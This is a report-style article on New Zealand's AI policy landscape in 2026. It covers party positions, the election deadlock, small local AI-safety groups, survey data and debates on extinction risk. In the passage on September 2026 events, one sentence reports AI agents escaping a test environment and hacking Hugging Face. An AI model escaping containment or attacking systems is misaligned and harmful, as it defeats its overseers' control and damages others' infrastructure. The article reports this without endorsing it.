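In July 2026 the Greens were the only party to have released an AI policy for the election, and that policy dealt only with data centres. Labour published a full plan on 9 September and the Greens on 12 October. The table compares four parties' positions as they stood when advance voting opened on 26 October.

| | AI office | Deepfakes | Automated government decisions | Regulation |
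|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | Opposed; departments share the work | No specific commitment | No specific commitment | Keep the light-touch approach |
| ACT | Someone in government to monitor developments overseas | Member's bill to criminalise sexual deepfakes | No specific commitment | Follow other countries quickly |
| Labour | Office in the prime minister's department | Ban non-consensual deepfake pornography | A person must remain accountable | Review existing laws and fill gaps; "proportionate" new standards |
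| Greens | Office that grows into an independent commission | Label AI-generated content | No full automation where it makes a substantive difference to people's lives | Public registers, audits of high-risk systems, rights to challenge and opt out |

The regulator promised in Labour's *AI in New Zealand's Interests Action Plan* (2026) is for online safety, although the headline of RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) calls it an AI regulator. Its remit would be wider than the planned social media ban for under-16s. The plan's Office of AI would coordinate policy, develop standards for responsible use, set expectations for government purchasing and identify emerging risks. Labour gives the Office no power to investigate or fine a company and would set it up from existing resources. This would only partly meet the open letter's request for a national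 body, depending on how much oversight the signatories wanted.

The rest of the plan is similarly moderate. Labour promises no AI Act, and it rejects the idea that New Zealand could or should "press pause on AI". It would add unions, artists and iwi (Māori tribes) to an expert advisory panel, and create a framework for creators to control AI's use of their work and be paid for it. News Wire reported that Labour's technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, told RNZ the plan would replace the 2025 strategy, but he could not say how much the plan would cost.

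The Greens' plan comes closest to the open letter, which both Green leaders signed. Its audits of high-risk algorithms are a form of risk-based regulation, and its independent commission could oversee the government as well as advise it. David Seymour, ACT's leader and the minister for regulation, questioned the need for new bodies, pointing out that the Department of Internal Affairs already has an online safety regulator. He did want someone in government to watch what other countries are doing, so National was the only one of these four parties content with the present arrangements.

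A law change lets the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits, automate some of its decisions. Labour's *AI in New Zealand's Interests* objects to this and promises "clear expectations" for human oversight, but doesn't say how much a person would have to do. An official who approves hundreds of computer recommendations a day is accountable for them but may not have considered any of them properly. The Greens would prohibit full automation of important decisions and let people opt out of AI-assisted ones, which would protect people more but probably cost more.

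The parties are most likely to agree on sexual deepfakes. Laura McClure, an ACT MP, made a fake nude picture of herself to show how easy it was, and her Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill passed its first reading on 20 May 2026. It was still before a select committee in late October. Unfinished bills lapse when Parliament is dissolved, so the new Parliament would have to vote to revive it. The parties with published AI policies also agreed that new data centres should supply their own electricity, and the Greens also called for a one-year pause on approving them.

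Neither main leader made AI a priority in the second televised debate, on 14 October. When asked whether primary schools should teach children about the dangers of AI, Luxon replied, "that's why I want to ban social media for under-16s" (Waiwiri-Smith, 2026, *How the second leaders' debate unfolded*). A social media ban would not address most of the harms raised in the open letter, many of which affect adults.

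Politicians were also using AI. National posted an AI-generated video to promote a cut to benefits for teenagers, ACT used an AI-generated picture of a "happy Māori couple", and Winston Peters, the leader of New Zealand First, shared AI content mocking Hipkins. Bronwyn Isaacs of the University of Waikato had already called for a law making parties disclose AI in their advertising, in *Playing politics with AI* (2025). In February 2026 the major parties agreed that nobody should use AI to deceive voters, but differed over whether to use it at all, according to 1News' *What parties say about the threat of AI to fool voters* (2026). Such promises do not bind outside groups, and Victoria University of Wellington's *AI is already creeping into election campaigns. NZ's rules aren't ready* (2026) warns that lobby groups can make the attack advertisements while parties keep their distance, and that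 foreign governments could interfere.

### The election result

Neither side won a majority in the 7 November election. The final count, on 27 November, gave National, ACT and New Zealand First 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to News Wire's *Winston Peters stays silent as coalition talks with Opportunity begin* (2026). They need Opportunity, a centrist party led by Qiulae Wong, to stay in power. Luxon repeatedly ruled out working with Opportunity during the campaign, but has since said that voters wanted more cooperation between parties, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026). Neither Luxon nor Wong mentioned AI in the remarks that Xinhua carried.

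The two leaders met on 29 November for talks that Luxon's office called "constructive". Two days later, Chapman (2026), in *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*, noted that some policies of New Zealand First, ACT and Opportunity directly contradict each other, and that the Greens had also signalled that they might work with National. National opposes an AI office, so creating one would probably require another party to make it a condition of its support. Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a government was unlikely to form before the new year, and Wong has not ruled out a second election. Until a government forms, Luxon remains caretaker prime minister and the light-touch approach stays in place.

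## Who in New Zealand works on existential risk from AI, and what do they argue?

Only a few people in New Zealand focus on catastrophic or existential risk from AI. The most active group has one part-time manager in the country, and about 80 people came to its first national conference. Two researchers study catastrophic risks of every kind, including AI, and a few other academics and technologists comment when journalists ask them. Political parties' AI policies mostly deal with harms that are already happening, such as sexual deepfakes and unfair automated decisions.

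### A small community in Christchurch

AI Safety Australia & New Zealand (AI Safety ANZ) is for people "interested in preventing existential risk from AI" (Leong, *AI Safety Australia and New Zealand*). Chris Leong and Yanni Kyriacos ran it part-time until April 2024, usually for less than ten hours a week combined. Kyriacos then worked on it full-time with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The group tries to bring more capable people into AI safety through meetups, career advice and introductions to employers, and does little research of its own.

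New Zealand was a minor part of this at first. When Kyriacos asked donors for another year's funding in 2025, the long-term aim was to make Australia the Southern Hemisphere's hub for AI safety. The newsletter then had 454 subscribers, and the group had sent recommendations to government inquiries into AI safety.

Michael Kerrison now directs AI Safety ANZ, with money from Coefficient Giving, a large American funder of AI safety work. Emma Humphrey manages its New Zealand activities part-time. She previously worked on AI projects for Britain's Home Office, including deepfake detection and bias in hiring algorithms. She started a meetup in Christchurch on AI risk and ethics that gained more than 500 members in nine months. Joining a meetup group takes little commitment, so attendance at the conference is a better guide to the community's size.

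The conference took place on 4 and 5 July 2026 at EPIC, an innovation campus in central Christchurch. The programme in AI Safety ANZ's *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026* included bioterrorism, model evaluation (testing what an AI model can do), bias detection and productivity. On the second day, participants were to work on problems specific to New Zealand and lead their own sessions.

The organisers sought US$5,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, to bring in people from other cities. The guest list in AI Safety ANZ's *Travel Grants for New Zealand's Inaugural AI Safety Conference* is the closest thing to a directory of the field. It includes a student at Victoria University of Wellington writing a thesis on policy responses to advanced AI, a former RAND researcher who works on AI hardware and biosecurity, and an engineer who evaluates models. It also includes an AI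 representative of the "Opportunities Party", which is apparently Opportunity, the party whose support National now needs to govern. Many of the others work in cybersecurity, accreditation or data governance, and existential risk is probably not their main concern.

Eleven people received NZ$500 each, and six or seven of them spoke at the conference. Humphrey returned the remaining NZ$2,922, partly because the money had arrived only about 50 days before the conference and some candidates already had other plans. Attendees who answered a survey rated the event 4.8 out of 5. The organisers had also set harder goals, including two joint research papers and a formal briefing to a body such as MBIE. They planned to check progress on these six to twelve months afterwards, so the results are not due before January 2027.

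They also wanted to set up a working group at the University of Otago or Victoria University of Wellington, which suggests that neither had one on this subject. The conference organisers came from the effective altruism community and from graduates of BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a leading existential risk.

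Humphrey next plans to open a shared office, and in *1 Year Lease* asked donors for NZ$31,800 to rent about 63 square metres at EPIC for a year. The leaseholder would be the Nelson AI Sandbox, a non-profit. *Nelson a “blueprint” for building community AI capacity* (Lang, 2024) describes it as building a region's ability to use AI. The office needs NZ$3,000 a month by July 2027 to support itself, and two members had promised a combined NZ$500. It was due to open on 1 November 2026, but the funding page lists no bids.

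The application describes more than 2,500 members of nearby meetups as a ready audience, but most of them belong to general technology groups. In May 2026 Christchurch AI, the largest local group devoted to AI, judging by its calendar, was advertising a user group for AI agent software, a webinar on managing agents, and an evening on AI governance.

### PauseAI and Good Ancestors New Zealand

AI Safety ANZ recruits and trains people, whereas PauseAI campaigns for AI companies to stop building more powerful systems until people can prove that the technology is safe and keep it "under democratic control", according to its *About Us* page. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. In February 2026, more than 300 people marched in London to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, which PauseAI (2026) described as the first step towards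 binding international regulation. PauseAI seeks a treaty that would halt frontier development "until global safety mechanisms are in place", according to a petition by PauseAI Australia.

In early 2026 PauseAI listed national chapters in 12 countries, including Australia, Kenya and Serbia, but not New Zealand. Tavera's *Pause AI New Zealand Meet-up* invited New Zealanders, on PauseAI's behalf, to a first online session "exploring whether New Zealand could have its own chapter". The meeting took place by the end of May 2026, and the event page lists two attendees. There seems to be no public record of a chapter, protest or submission since. The meeting may have come too early, because extinction risk did not become major news in New Zealand until September.

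PauseAI Australia is also small, with 70 newsletter subscribers in January 2026. Its volunteers have protested in Melbourne and made submissions to government, and they say they prompted five politicians to sign an international statement against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Their petition for mandatory safety tests and a pause treaty drew 168 signatures in September 2025, and the responsible minister declined to commit to either.

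Good Ancestors New Zealand has instead used the election, releasing an AI Election Scorecard on 19 October 2026, a week before advance voting opened. It is the only release listed on Scoop's *Good Ancestors New Zealand* page. The group said that parties had set out how they would manage the risks that advanced AI poses to New Zealanders and to national security. Its headline was that the parties agreed on the risks but not the solutions.

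It is unclear who runs the group. An Australian charity with nearly the same name is "dedicated to reducing existential risk", according to Good Ancestors Policy's *Submission No 18* (2023). That charity coordinates a campaign that published its own election scorecard, announced in Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The similar names and methods suggest, but do not prove, a connection.

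The parties that discuss the risks of advanced AI have changed their positions since the previous election. In August 2023, PHCC, a public health communication centre at the University of Otago, published replies from all five parties then in Parliament to questions about long-term global risks. One party mentioned pandemics and one mentioned cyberattacks, but none expressed concern about out-of-control AI.

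### What the public thinks about catastrophic risks

John Kerr, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson surveyed more than 1,000 New Zealanders about preparing for catastrophes, and published the results in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. In *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, they report that 66% supported government plans for specific catastrophic risks, and 60% supported a dedicated commission or agency to monitor and report on these risks. Both majorities are well outside the margin of error. Between 8% and 15% were opposed, depending on the measure, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure.

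These results are weak evidence of public opinion on AI. The examples in the finding on government plans are nuclear war and engineered pandemics. "Potentially runaway" AI appears only in the researchers' own list of catastrophic risks, alongside volcanic eruptions and severe space weather. Someone who wants the government to prepare for a pandemic may still regard rogue AI as science fiction. The 60% also supported a body that would monitor all of these risks, rather than the AI office that Labour and the Greens propose. Kerr and colleagues mention a 2024 government survey that found overwhelming support for official responsibility for threats from emerging technologies, but that category is also much wider than AI.

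Support rose with age, education and income, but hardly differed by political orientation, gender or ethnicity. Trust in scientists was the strongest predictor of support. That could make support less secure for AI than for pandemics, because AI researchers disagree publicly about whether extinction is a serious possibility.

Boyd runs a consultancy, Adapt Research, and a charity, Islands for the Future of Humanity. *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, by Boyd and Wilson, describes Wilson as a professor of public health whose main interests are pandemics and nuclear war. The two have argued for a central body on extreme risks since well before the survey. Boyd and Wilson (2021) wanted it to be apolitical and transparent, and to anticipate threats as well as respond to them. An article in the same journal, *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*,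 argues for a smaller step on AI, a dedicated policy team that would apply new research to New Zealand and work out how the country could best contribute to global solutions.

Much of their other work concerns resilience, such as how farmers would produce food if imported fuel stopped arriving. Such preparation would help if AI-assisted cyberattacks caused a long disruption to shipping or payments, but much less if people lost control of a highly capable AI. New Zealand's distance from other countries could protect it from fallout or infection, but its computers are connected to the same networks as everyone else's.

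### From Butler's letter to the call for a slowdown

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in Canterbury, warned in a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* that machines were evolving and would one day rule over people. In Science Media Centre's *AI Safety Summit in the UK* (2023), Albert Bifet of the University of Waikato called this the first warning about AI and cited it as evidence that such fears are not new. The summit produced the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments agreed that AI could pose catastrophic risks. New Zealand was not among the 29 signatories.

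Bifet objected that warnings from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI who had begun to speak about its dangers, could inadvertently help companies restrict open research. He also wanted the summit to discuss how AI could reduce other existential risks, in which he included climate change and war.

Two University of Canterbury academics were more critical of the summit. Jeremy Moses, a political scientist, pointed out that much of the language of existential risk came from people with a stake in selling AI. Giulio Valentino Dalla Riva, a data scientist, was less afraid of "super-human robots" than of governments using surveillance software against dissidents. In response to a summit session on whether humans might lose control of advanced AI, he said many people already have no control over the algorithms behind their credit scores or the policing of their neighbourhoods.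 Hema Sridhar, of a University of Auckland research centre, wanted any measures to cover long-term risks as well as immediate ones.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and warned that AI could wipe out humanity. The heads of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI called for a slowdown. AI agents had also recently escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Manhire (2026) reported in *What could NZ do better* that US President Donald Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said stronger regulation would help China.

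Andrew Lensen, one of the open letter's three writers, told *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) that he would "love to see" a global agreement to slow AI development but found it hard to imagine in the current political environment. In 2023 he accused technology executives of scaremongering about an AI takeover and said he was much more concerned about the next five years. He still suspects that "tech oligarchs" may promote extinction fears as marketing or to keep out competitors, but he now also rejects the view that AI is all hype and the warnings should be ignored.

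Tom Barraclough founded the Brainbox Institute, a New Zealand research organisation, and a technology start-up called Syncopate. He told Manhire that AI might cause a catastrophe without any great leap in technology, because it is very good at operating computers, and computers run hospitals, banks, cars and power supplies. An AI that went wrong would do little harm in a society of farmers with hand tools. This is a good argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, but a weaker one that it could cause extinction, since people could survive the failure of all these systems.

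That month, the legal scholar Alexander Gillespie also offered three principles for New Zealand's position on global AI risk, in *Prioritise the greatest risks*. Judging by the title, he seems closer to those who want the gravest dangers dealt with first. He is not the Gillespie who worked on the University of Melbourne trust study.

### Does extinction distract from present harms?

Work on existential risk in New Zealand is too small to take much money or staff from anything else. Donors to AI safety funded the conference's travel grants, which totalled NZ$5,500. The same people often work on both kinds of harm. Humphrey previously worked on hiring bias and deepfakes, and her guest list included a leader of the domestic campaign Regulate AI.

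Competition for attention is a more serious problem, because ministers and journalists have limited time for AI. Nobody has measured whether the September coverage displaced stories about scams or biased software. The Greens' plan, released about a month later, still dealt mostly with present harms. Critics of extinction talk would predict the opposite, though this is only one case.

Barraclough argued that saying an AI agent "went rogue" can distract people from who set it running. He told Manhire that "somebody, somewhere hit the enter key" after choosing the model, its resources, its safeguards and how to supervise it. People can take extinction seriously and still hold companies responsible for these decisions, and doing so would help against both small and large harms.

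Suspicion about motives is reasonable when a chief executive asks for regulation that would burden smaller rivals. It is less reasonable when an employee resigns, and neither person's motives determine whether the danger is real. Bifet's worry about open research is stronger because it concerns a policy's effects rather than its supporters' motives. A ban on freely available models would harm New Zealand's businesses and researchers, most of whom adapt models that others have built. But it might prevent some misuse, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

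Some remedies would serve both sides, such as the AI institute Lensen wants, which would deal with existing harms as well as "emerging or existential ones". Others would serve only one. A treaty to pause frontier AI would not help a woman whose photograph someone has already turned into a fake nude, and labels on AI-generated pictures would not stop a company from training a dangerous model. Campaigners with little access to politicians therefore have to choose what to ask for first.

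### Can a small country influence frontier AI?

In its application for travel grants, AI Safety ANZ makes the most ambitious case for New Zealand's influence. New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, but was the first developed country to sign a free trade agreement with China, so it might be able to mediate between them. It can also pass laws quickly, as when it banned most semi-automatic weapons within a month of the Christchurch attacks. It has been nuclear-free by law since 1987, and the organisers hope to extend that precedent to an "Anti-AI Proliferation Treaty".

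The nuclear precedent has two weaknesses. New Zealand could keep nuclear ships out because they needed its ports, but AI companies need little from New Zealand. The country's market is tiny, and its first large AI data centre, in Southland, is not expected to operate until 2028. New Zealand also ratified the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. A treaty on frontier AI would have the same problem if the United States and China stayed out, and Trump's response in September makes American support unlikely for now.

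Lensen's examples suggest that cost is the main obstacle. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer because industry had a clear alternative to the harmful chemicals and the switch was fairly cheap. The Paris Agreement on climate change called for much bigger changes, and the world missed its target of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Slowing frontier AI looks more like the climate case, because companies have no cheap substitute for the systems they would have to stop building. Lensen thinks that, like the climate conferences, the AI summits held since 2023 have failed to bring about systemic change.

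He therefore recommends that New Zealand join with other middle powers, an approach that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, promoted at Davos in 2026. Lensen and colleagues had already suggested the Christchurch Call as a model for safer AI, though a pause would cost companies far more than removing terrorist videos did. Barraclough thinks New Zealand could "play an outsized role in standards development", where technical skill can matter more than the size of a country's economy. New Zealanders already contribute a little to international work on AI safety. AI Forum NZ sent comments on the 2024 interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* from a group that included Michael Witbrock, an AI professor at the University of Auckland.

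New Zealand is better placed to reduce its own exposure. Barraclough wants the country to have enough computing power that people would not immediately lose access to AI if the internet cables were cut. He thinks the first task is to help people and businesses make informed decisions about the technology. Both measures would make some disasters less damaging without making frontier models safer. They would also need political leadership, and Barraclough told Manhire that he could not point to an MP "who can keep up with it".
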